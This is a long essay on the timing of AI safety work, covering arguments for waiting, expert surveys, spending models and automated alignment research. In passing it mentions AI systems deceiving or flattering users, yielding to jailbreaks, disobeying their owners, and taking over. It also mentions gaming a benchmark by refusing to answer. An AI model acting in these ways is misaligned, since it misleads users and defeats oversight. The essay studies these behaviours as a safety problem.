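The argument for waiting can be strong. Suppose a donor has $1 million for safety research and can earn 5% a year after inflation. In twenty years the fund will be worth about $2.65 million. If researchers can by then do twice as much with each dollar, because they have real systems to study, the fund will buy 5.3 times as much research as it would today. Even with a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives first and makes the money useless, the donor can expect 2.65 times as much research by waiting. On these figures, spending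 now is better only if the chance of an early arrival is above about 81%.

The example assumes that enough money can make research go at any speed. If some of the work takes twenty-five years no matter how many people do it, as in Soares's model, a fund that opens five years before the deadline is too late, whatever its size. The example also assumes somebody sets up the fund. A person who decides AI safety can wait will more likely spend the money on something else, and a student who makes the same decision will train for another career.

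Hanson's case rests on his expectation that AI will resemble broad categories of technology such as energy or transport, with many competing suppliers whose products improve gradually and who mostly deal with problems as they appear. AI systems would take over roles in which people now help and hurt one another, such as employer, landlord, soldier or judge, and competition would limit the harm as it does today. If a taxi firm's scheduling system stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. If a system running a whole company stopped obeying the investors, that would be a kind of coup that companies already know how to guard against. Other people would have little to fear from it, and the owner's liability insurance could cover any losses they suffered.

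The alternative is that AI progress is "lumpy," by which Hanson means that a few large breakthroughs might carry one team far ahead of everyone else. He finds this implausible because progress is often lumpy in a small area of technology but averages out over a wide one, and mental tasks are about as wide an area as there is. His 2014 review of Bostrom's book, titled *I Still Don't Get Foom*, also centered on his doubt that one project could outrun the rest of the world. He doesn't mind small groups studying unlikely scenarios on small budgets, but he objects that so many of the people who take the long-term future seriously treat this scenario as the default.

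A commenter on *Linkpost*, a forum thread about the essay, complained that Hanson gives his own argument for safety without engaging with others' arguments for danger. That is mostly fair, but Hanson's closing question deserves an answer. He asks why the many AI risk experts who reject the idea of one system suddenly overwhelming the world still think early work on control is especially valuable.

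One reply is that competition and insurance work only under certain conditions. The taxi firm notices the fault because passengers are left standing in the street, but it would not notice a fault in a system that scheduled taxis perfectly until the firm could no longer replace it. Competing systems check one another only if they fail in different ways, and systems that developers build by the same methods could share the same fault. Insurance cannot cover a loss larger than the insurer can pay, or one that leaves nobody to claim. None of these problems requires a sudden jump. In 2023 Hanson still discussed the fear of "foom," a sudden takeoff, but a reader quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears?* pointed out that many worried people expect a slow one. These replies show how a gradual technology could still get out of control, but they don't answer Hanson's point about knowledge, because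 they don't show that researchers could have prevented this by starting in 2014.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's own institute, made a related criticism. In a 2020 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, he said that the classic arguments had received surprisingly little scrutiny given how many people had relied on them. He thought they depended heavily on a sudden jump in ability, and on abstract concepts too loose to support firm conclusions. They also tended to treat a machine's abilities and goals as separate, as if engineers would build a very capable machine and only then discover its goals. In machine learning the two develop together during training, so engineers may see bad behaviour early and correct it.

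Garfinkel still wanted more people to work on AI safety. The risk could be real even if Bostrom's argument for it is flawed, and people have since made arguments for it that assume gradual progress. Garfinkel's criticism weakens the case for Bostrom's particular scenario more than the case for having some researchers work on the problem. It matters most to people comparing AI safety with other good causes, because that comparison depends on how likely the danger is.

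### Beyond the foreseeable horizon

Oren Etzioni tried to settle how far off superintelligence was by asking experts. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society of AI researchers, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it had honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when the fellows thought we would achieve it. Eighty of them (41%) replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details.

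| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon," and by that standard 74 of the 80 respondents supported his view. He concluded that few experts believe AI is a threat to humanity.

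The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had never asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about one, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and was surprised to be counted among those who saw no danger. They wrote that, by the same reasoning, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that Etzioni could have written the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

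Etzioni's survey results differ little from Bostrom's. The median answers in Bostrom's surveys put even odds on human-level AI by 2040, with superintelligence probably arriving later. Someone who held those views in 2016 would have had to tell Etzioni "more than 25 years," which meant after 2041. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Dafoe and Russell's fuller analysis also found the results similar.

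"More than 25 years" is also a poor guide to when work should start, because it covers both 26 years and 500. Someone who thinks the work takes thirty years would need to start now if superintelligence were 26 years away, but could wait if it were 500. A quarter of Etzioni's fellows had said "never," but experts can be wrong about what is impossible. Dafoe and Russell recall that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine." Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. One mistake doesn't show that experts are usually wrong, but it does show that even a confident "never" is weak evidence when a single idea could change the answer.

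Etzioni gave a friendly response, in which he apologized for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He didn't concede the argument, and wrote that time would tell. His objection was almost entirely about when superintelligence would arrive, so the speed of AI progress since 2016 bears on it more directly than on Hanson's arguments.

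Experts still disagree about the risk. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe ranging from effectively zero (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). When estimates differ this much, counting expert opinions can't settle how much to prepare.

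### A normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating superintelligence as something to prepare for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. They reject the habit, common to optimists and pessimists, of treating AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). They think AI will have important effects, but expect them to arrive over decades, as people find uses for it and organizations adapt.

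Governments should therefore aim first to reduce their uncertainty, they argue, and meet catastrophic risks mainly with resilience, which is a society's ability to absorb damage and recover. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sorts their proposals into four groups:

- protection for democratic institutions and civil society
- the technical and policy skills that any effective defence will need
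- measures that help whichever way AI develops
- measures that make sense only if AI stays under human control.

They reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, as infeasible and probably harmful. They think drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

They still held this position in May 2026, when they wrote in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. They think governments have neglected resilience because it requires better ordinary policymaking, and restricting AI companies looks easier. They warn that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience will later be forced into extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well.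 Like Bostrom's, this is an argument for starting early, but it concerns a different danger and proposes a different remedy.

The disagreement with Bostrom is therefore mostly about takeoff. In a passage of the essay reposted by a forum user, Tea, the two men explain that because they reject a fast takeoff, they see no need to look beyond the world they describe. They argue that if that world arrives, people will be better placed to prepare for whatever comes next. Hanson makes the same argument for waiting, and it fails if events move faster than people can respond.

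Their critics have replied at length, though not always well. In 2026, oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggested that the essay it criticizes is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence that the essay is false. A commenter noted that the blogger Scott Alexander had already made much of the same case.

A better reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor, by their own account, describe what they think is the median outcome and give no probabilities. A reader could accept their whole picture as the most likely future and still want some preparation for a sudden superintelligence, just as homeowners buy insurance even though their houses probably won't burn down. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that insurance doesn't damage the house, while drastic controls on AI might do a lot of damage to society. This is a serious objection to bans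 and strict licensing, but a much weaker one to technical safety research, which costs the public little and restricts nobody.

### Attention to present harms

Some critics say that talk of superintelligence does harm, whether or not the danger is real, by distracting people from the discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to workers' rights that AI already causes. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports this criticism in its coverage of a poll in which half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, objected that asking the question that way already promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

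The objection assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to others. Neither slow nor fast progress in AI would refute it, but researchers can measure whether this effect occurs. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its present effects on society or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but not less about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

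These experiments are good evidence against the claim as it applies to public opinion. They don't test whether legislators have less time for privacy law after a hearing on extinction, or whether a foundation that funds alignment research gives less to work on discrimination. Distraction is more plausible in those cases, because legislators' time and foundations' money are more limited than people's capacity for worry.

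Skeptics of superintelligence can also give governments an excuse to do nothing. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, praised Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but added that their argument doesn't extend to laws against the harms of existing AI, such as misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage.

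## Which work to do early and which to leave for later

Safety work includes activities as different as recruiting a student, raising money and proving a theorem about one kind of AI system, and their value changes differently over time. "Start now" and "wait" are therefore both coarse advice. Soares argues that some research can't be rushed, and Hanson argues that savings grow. Someone who accepts both points can do some kinds of work early and leave others for later.

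### Ord's five effects

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute, wrote a 2014 essay on when to do work aimed at reducing existential risk. He separated object-level work, on the safety problem itself, from work such as recruiting, fundraising and choosing priorities. He then described one effect that favours working later and four that favour working earlier.

Our nearsightedness about future risks favours delaying work. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that AI was not the largest risk, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She couldn't have known this beforehand, but by starting so early she put herself "unnecessarily at the mercy of bad luck."

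Course setting means checking whether the whole effort is going in the right direction, and changing direction if it isn't. A movement that is training the wrong kind of specialist wastes fewer careers if it notices in the second year than in the twentieth. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, such as a degree or a better-run organization, and people who make these gains early have longer to use them.

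Growth is labour that produces more labour later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much research after two or three decades. Recruiting can do much better for a while, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could very well produce a hundred hours of work later. He expected the pace to drop once the easiest people to reach had joined. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

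Soares's 25-year pieces of work take that long because of their serial depth, the number of research steps that people must do one after another. Ord was less sure of this effect than of anything else in the essay. Deep research may be like building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish one storey before they start the next, but the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years early. Neither man had data on AI safety research. If Soares's figure is right, serial depth is one of the main reasons to begin decades ahead, but if a couple of years is enough, it is no reason to start that early.

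Ord used the same expert surveys as Bostrom and estimated that most of the risk from AI lay at least 25 to 35 years away. He guessed that, over such a period, object-level research in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Labour that produced growth or improved the direction of the effort could plausibly be worth ten times as much. If he meant both guesses as comparisons with later research, they imply that an hour of good recruiting in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of research that year.

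He did not calculate either figure, but neither is hard to reach. Suppose early researchers have a 50% chance each of picking the right risk, picking the right approach to it, and doing work that nobody else would have done anyway. If better tools will also halve the labour needed later, multiplying the four halves gives a sixteenth. A movement that grows by 10% a year becomes ten times as large in about 24 years, and one that grows by 20% a year does so in less than 13. The growth figure depends on the date, though, because growth of 10% a year would only have tripled the movement between 2014 and 2026.

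Ord concluded that people should put more of their effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and leave more of the object-level research for the decades after that. He made an exception for early research that also serves course setting or growth. A few researchers might have to study the risk early to find out whether it was credible, or to make the subject respectable enough for universities. Early research would also help keep donors and recruits, who would lose interest in a cause that stayed abstract for too long.

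The exceptions may be larger than Ord allowed. A doctoral student who publishes a mistaken paper on AI safety has done object-level work of little value, but she has also trained as a researcher and shown others that people can write such papers. A field that recruits researchers this way can't leave publishing for later. Ord's distinction still helps people choose between two projects, since they can ask which one would leave people, money or knowledge behind if its main idea turned out to be wrong.

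### Hedging against an early arrival

Ord later added a note to the essay, saying that his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt had pointed out another reason for early object-level work and accepting that the effect could be large. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) sets out the argument. Nobody knows when AI will arrive, and more people will probably work on its safety each year. If it arrives early, only people working now will have been able to help. There will have been few of them, so each extra year of one person's work makes more difference than it would if AI arrived late.

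The mathematics starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose a solution takes somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, and the true figure is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold steps between them. Raising the total effort from 10 researcher-years to 100 then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from 10,000 to 100,000 also adds 25 points, but costs a thousand times as much. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort, x, and the value of one more unit is the slope of that curve:

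chance of success = a + k × ln(x)

value of one extra unit = k / x

In this example k is about 0.11. One more researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points if the total by the deadline is 100, and a tenth of that if the total is 1,000. If an early arrival is only a fifth as likely as a late one, but would come when people had done only a tenth as much work, an extra researcher-year aimed at the early case is still worth twice as much as one aimed at the late case.

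Cotton-Barratt defined an early arrival as roughly human-level AI within 20 years, and a late one as 20 to 70 years away. His first model compares the direct value of an extra unit of work on each:

value (early) / value (late) = p(early)/p(late) × n(early)/n(late) × r(late)/r(early)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant present work will be when AI arrives (Ord's nearsightedness), and r is the total work people will have done on the problem by the deadline. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the three ratios from researchers at the institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. On these figures, an extra unit of work was worth about three times as much if it was aimed at AI arriving within 20 years, even though the researchers thought such an early arrival only about a fifth as likely as a later one.

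The first model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much people do later. His second model assumes the opposite, that work on each problem grows exponentially from whatever people have already done. Someone who adds 1% to the total today then leaves it 1% higher at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, 1% more work adds the same amount to the chance of success however large the total is, so the arrival date no longer matters. The remaining terms are the two probabilities and h, the work that people have done on each problem so far:

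value (early) / value (late) = p(early)/p(late) × h(late)/h(early)

Multiplying 0.22 by the median estimate of the last ratio, 3, gives about 0.66. Counting only growth, work aimed at the late case was worth about one and a half times as much as work aimed at the early case. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

The researchers disagreed widely about the inputs. In the table below, a figure above 1 favours work on the early case, and each row after the first replaces one median with the highest or lowest estimate.

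| Inputs | Direct value | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| All medians | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Early arrival 1.7 times as likely as late | 25.5 | 5.1 |
| Early arrival 0.17 times as likely as late | 2.6 | 0.51 |
| Late problem gets 30 times as much work in total | 9.9 | – |
| Late problem gets only 1.4 times as much work in total | 0.46 | – |

In the growth model, the choice depends mainly on how likely an early arrival is. Work on the late case is better at the median estimate, but work on the early case is better if an early arrival is more than a third as likely as a late one. In the direct model, work on the early case is better unless the probability is below a fifteenth, and all eight researchers who estimated it put it well above that. The amount of work others will do later matters more in this model. Someone who expects governments and companies to put a lot of effort into safety as AGI approaches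 should work on the early case, while someone who expects them to ignore safety has much less reason to.

Cotton-Barratt hesitated to take any of these outputs at face value. He concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, so people should pursue both, perhaps giving early arrival more attention than it was getting. He also suspected that people avoid preparing for early arrival because they hate looking foolish. If someone correctly gives it a 1% chance, 99 times out of 100 it won't happen, and twenty years of preparation will look like a waste.

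The models depend heavily on the logarithm, as he acknowledged, and Soares's argument is a reason to doubt it. Under logarithmic returns, a little extra work always helps slightly. But if some of the research takes 25 years however many people do it, extra work on a complete solution won't help if AI arrives in ten. The need to do research in sequence is usually a reason to hurry, but here it is a reason to give up on the earliest arrival dates and prepare for later ones. Cotton-Barratt partly avoids this problem by suggesting that people who prepare for an early arrival make assumptions about what the AI will be like and try to solve only some cases of the safety problem. That should take less time, but it is useful only if the assumptions are right.

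### Spending money or saving it

Donors face a simpler version of the question because they can save money for later, whereas nobody can save labour. The earlier example compared a donor spending $1 million immediately with spending it all twenty years later. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens let the donor spend gradually and treated the date of AGI as uncertain.

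In Dickens's model, all donors act as one and decide once a decade how much to spend. They don't know how much safety research will be needed. If they have paid for enough by the time AGI arrives, they can spend any money left on good things. If they haven't, everyone dies. With a median arrival date of 2050, the best plan is to spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely and then up to about 3% of capital a year. With a median ten years away, the donors spend 5% a year for the first decade. With a median a century away, they spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. Dickens called it a toy model and trusted only the direction of the result, which is that donors should spend faster if AGI is closer.

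The most important of the unrealistic assumptions Dickens listed for the model is that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly. This removes serial depth, so nobody can use the model to show that saving is safe. The low spending rates also come partly from counting money left over after AGI as valuable. In an earlier draft, Dickens counted only the chance of survival, and the best plan was to spend a much larger share of the money each decade, in some cases all of it.

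In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) also counted only the chance of success. They modeled the donors of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, as a single donor who can pay for research or for influence over the companies that build AI. In their model, unspent money grows, while past research and influence gradually lose their value. Doubling the research budget in any one year produces only 1.23 times as much progress. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

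They concluded that donors should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%, compared with an actual rate of at most 3%. The approximate best rates for the years up to 2030 depend on when AGI is likely to arrive and how hard it is to make safe:

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
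| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The bottom row has both the highest and the lowest rate. If the problem is hard, a small budget leaves the donor on the flat early part of the curve, where money has little effect. A donor who expects AGI in 2050 can save enough to reach the steep part, but one who expects it in 2030 has no time to save and has to spend immediately.

The figure for actual spending is less certain than it looks because it depends on an assumption about how much of one foundation's money was meant for AI. Cook and Corlouer compared the $80 million that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, spent on AI risk in 2021 with a sixth of its $17.8 billion, assuming that at least that much was meant for AI. If the true share was a tenth, the foundation was already spending about 4.5% a year, which is close to 5% but still well below the 10% or more recommended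 in most of the table.

The model has around 40 adjustable inputs. Cook chose the values and wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." The two men thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out research that other people pay for. If universities and companies do a lot of safety work on their own, a donor's schedule hardly matters. They also assumed that nothing the donor does can change when AGI arrives, whereas Bostrom's 2026 model of timing treats the launch date as a choice. They were puzzled that the best rate went up both when they assumed that research is highly serial, as Soares would expect, and when they assumed that it is easy to divide among many people.

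They put the movement's money at $32.3 billion and assumed it would grow by 20% a year, slowing to 8.5%. More than half of it was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after they published. A donor who saves for a later emergency risks losing the savings before it comes, which is a reason to spend sooner that Hanson's argument for investing leaves out. In late November 2022, Cook added a version in which returns vary at random, capital can shrink, and nearly all the other inputs are uncertain. The best fixed spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and about 6% afterwards. He warned that these results came from few simulations, but they agree with the original advice to spend faster.

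A donor doesn't need an exact forecast to follow such a plan. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared a forecast with a median of 2027 and one with a median of 2039. In the model, a donor who goes from being nearly certain of the later date to nearly certain of the earlier one, and changes plan to match, improves the outcome by about 40%. The reverse change improves it by about 20%. Shifting one's confidence by less than ten percentage points makes little or no difference. On these figures, wrongly assuming a late date is the worse mistake, and most debate about the exact odds isn't worth a donor's time.

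These models conflict less than they seem to with Ord, who wanted most object-level work to come later, because a donor who spends money on training researchers is still investing in growth. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the stock of research includes skilled people as well as knowledge. They also built a model that separates the two, and its result was closer to Ord's. Each year, the user of that model chooses between building capacity (people, skills and trust) and using it up on work that helps at once but soon goes out of date. With a median arrival of 2040 or 2050, the best plan uses up no more than about 3% of capacity a year at first, compared with 5% to 10% for a median of 2030.

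Dickens got a more extreme result when a commenter asked him about labour. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, that capacity building would add 20% a year, and that the median date of AGI was 2050. The best plan in the model was to spend all effort on building capacity until 2050, and only then start research. This makes some sense, because a field with 1% of the labour it needs takes about 25 years to grow a hundredfold at 20% a year, and early research is mostly wasted if too little research is as bad as none. But under this plan, no safety research is done if AGI arrives before 2050, which has a 50% chance by assumption. Dickens was not sure he had modelled labour correctly. The example mainly shows how much the best plan depends on whether partial progress counts. It does count in Cotton-Barratt's models, which is why their results support doing some research immediately.

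### Planning for several dates at once

By 2026 many people in the field expected AGI within a few years, and the usual advice had reversed. They had to ask whether decade-long projects were still worth starting. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argued that they often are. His forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. He gives a median date of 2038, a one in five chance that it arrives within five years of the essay, and an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years after it.

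He thinks everyone's forecast should be about that wide, because well-informed experts disagree and nobody can tell which are right. Many of the experts are also unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AGI soon, gives a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental tasks, but his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord warns officials against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the experts agree. Ord expects them to keep disagreeing until the event is very close, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. This answers Hanson's advice to wait until a problem appears, but it assumes that the signs will be late or unclear.

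Ord wants governments and universities to prepare more for an early arrival. He thinks people who already work on AI safety may be doing too much of this, acting as if AI will come early when they should only guard against the possibility. One example of what they neglect is writing a book, which needs about five years to have a real effect. Ord puts the chance that transformative AI will come first at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Other projects that take a long time to have an effect include founding a research field, doing a doctorate and rising through a government department. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the risk that AI comes first.

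The 80% is too high, because a book's influence is spread over many years. Suppose it spreads evenly over the ten years after the first five. On Ord's forecast, the chance that transformative AI has not yet come falls from 80% to about 50% over those ten years, so only about 60% of the influence arrives in time. That loss is modest, and a project with twice the effect of the alternatives would still be the better choice. Ord also argues, as Cotton-Barratt does, that direct work has more effect now because AI safety has fewer people than it will have later. He thinks that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. In an interview that July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he still put transformative AI about a decade away.

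Ord also bases advice on the fact that a later arrival means a less familiar world. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. In another nine, different companies may be in the lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and voters may feel strongly about AI because many of them have lost their jobs to it. Plans that depend on the people now in charge would then be less useful, and plans that look hopeless today may become possible. This political nearsightedness is a reason to choose flexible projects over ones tailored to present conditions, and to avoid staking the field's reputation on a date that may pass without incident.

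People who argue for concentrating on early dates usually appeal to leverage, which is how much difference a person's work would make if AI arrived at a given time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three cases, in which AI systems take over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It accepts that an early arrival is more neglected and more dangerous, so each person could remove more risk. But with more time, the field would have more money, more people and a better understanding of the problem. Forethought reports past growth in effective altruism of 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would multiply the movement's resources by two to six.

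The paper adds a term that Cotton-Barratt's models lack. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world that survives is a good one:

value of reducing takeover risk = reduction in the risk × value of the future without a takeover

One of the two authors gave the second term a value of 0.21 for arrival in 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, while the other gave 0.044 and 0.068. Both gave 2045 a lower value than 2035. They feared that a very early arrival would let a handful of people seize power, and that a very late one would give authoritarian governments, especially China's, more control over the future. By these figures, the future is worth 29% or 54% more if arrival is in 2035 rather than 2027. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore focus on the 2027 case only if they could cut the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

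Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now probably meet that condition. Donors probably don't, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, whereas new organizations can grow over a decade. Donors may also later be able to pay for AI systems to do safety research. People who want to improve the world after AGI, for instance by preventing coups, should focus on AGI arriving even later, because humanity is then more likely to keep control of AI, and their work is wasted if humanity loses control.

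The two authors' values for the same future differ by a factor of almost five, and they describe several of the inputs as "illegible guesses." They admit that on another day they might have ranked 2027 first. The numbers are therefore weak evidence, and even if they are right, they change the answer by a factor of only about one and a half, compared with the factor of ten that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave for the difference in total effort. The division of labour between researchers and donors is better supported, because people can redirect their own work in a week while large sums take years to spend well, whatever the future is worth.

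### The early advice in hindsight

Ord's 2014 advice assumed that AGI was 25 to 35 years away. If his current median is right, it was 24 years away, so his estimate was close. If Kokotajlo's median is right, it was only 16 years away, which would leave much less time to benefit from growth. Ord's use of the date has changed more than the date itself. In 2014 he reasoned mainly from the median, and in 2026 he tells people to plan for the whole range. Cotton-Barratt had already made this correction in his objection.

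Nearsightedness was as serious a problem as Ord had warned. Nobody in 2014 could run an experiment on a large language model, so researchers studying the details of the eventual systems would have had to guess what those details were. The same problem affected the work that Cotton-Barratt recommended as insurance. His colleagues' median estimate was that present work would be one and a half times as relevant to AI within 20 years as to AI after that, but neither scenario included the methods behind today's systems. People who followed his suggestion to assume a particular kind of AI could easily have assumed the wrong one.

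The advice to favour growth has held up better. Ord recalls that when Allan Dafoe first described AI governance to him, about ten years before the 2026 essay, he didn't know what Dafoe was talking about. The field now has hundreds of practitioners whom governments are eager to consult. By headcount alone, this far exceeds the tenfold return Ord had guessed. But he chose a successful example, and some of those people would have entered the field anyway as AI became famous. The fair measure is how many years earlier they joined and how much they had learned by the time governments wanted their advice.

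Ord had also proposed switching to more object-level research after about a decade, and that decade ended in 2024. By then researchers had real systems to study, so the main reason for delay was much weaker. Anyone who still accepts all of the 2014 essay should therefore put far more of their effort into research now than they did then.

Cotton-Barratt's advice depended on an early arrival being more likely than people's behaviour implied. On a rough reading of Ord's 2026 forecast, the kind of AI Ord describes has a little under a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, when Cotton-Barratt's early period ends, and a similar chance of arriving in the following fifty years. That puts the ratio of the two probabilities close to 1, compared with the 0.22 that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues had estimated. With the other medians unchanged, the direct model gives 15 and the growth model gives 3, so both results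 now support preparing for an early arrival.

The other medians have probably changed, because people have acted on the argument. The median estimate in 2015 was that people had done about three times as much work on the late case as on the early one. If Ord is right that the field now leans heavily toward early dates, that ratio may have reversed. If people have now done three times as much work on the early case, the growth model gives 1 × 1/3, and the late case is again the better investment.

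## The case for doing most of the safety work late, and what waiting costs

Researchers who start early have to guess what kind of system they are making safe, which is the nearsightedness that worried Ord. Some AI developers conclude that most safety work should come in the last stage before superintelligence, when nearly finished systems exist and can do much of the research themselves. Developers would then have to trust the systems that help them, and hold back a machine that might cure diseases until the research was done. In 2026 Bostrom tried to work out how long people alive today should want to wait.

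### Letting AI do the research

A hundred people working on a problem for ten years put in 1,000 researcher-years. If a developer can run enough copies of a human-level AI system to match 10,000 researchers, the copies put in 5,000 researcher-years in six months, and they can study the real system instead of guessing at it. They might even shorten the research that Soares thinks nobody can speed up. A system that thinks fifty times as fast as a person would do 25 years of thinking in six months, although it would still have to wait for any experiment that takes months to run.

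OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on a very large scale. To check the automated researcher's work, the team planned to have AI systems help people judge the output of other systems. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

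People would eventually have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so the team looked for a version of that problem they could already study. In December 2023 they reported using a model about as capable as 2019's GPT-2 to supervise the training of the far more capable GPT-4. On language tasks, the resulting model performed much better than its supervisor, at roughly the level of GPT-3.5, but worse than GPT-4 could with good supervision.

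The team lasted ten months. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This is only one case, but any plan to do the work late would require a company to give safety a large share of its computing power when a breakthrough is close, which is when its other teams want that power most.

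Anthropic, the rival company that Leike joined, and researchers in its fellowship programme took up the idea in 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that reduces safety failures in language models with very little human help. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) returned to the problem of a weak model supervising a strong one, using agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and revised their methods. Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed human researchers, and took this as a sign that automating such research was already practical.

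### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to fix ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). The agents, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude, proposed data and methods for post-training (further training of a model that already works), tested them and used the scores to try again. A method had to improve several safety benchmarks at once and leave the model's general ability mostly intact. Without the requirement to preserve general ability, an agent could have reduced deception by training the model not to answer questions.

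Anthropic reports that the agents found fixes for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones they had practised on. They still worked when the models were tested with Petri, a tool that runs long conversations designed to make a model misbehave.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the researchers closed 20%. For example, a model that started out honest in 60% of the test cases would reach 94% with the agents' methods and 68% with the researchers'.

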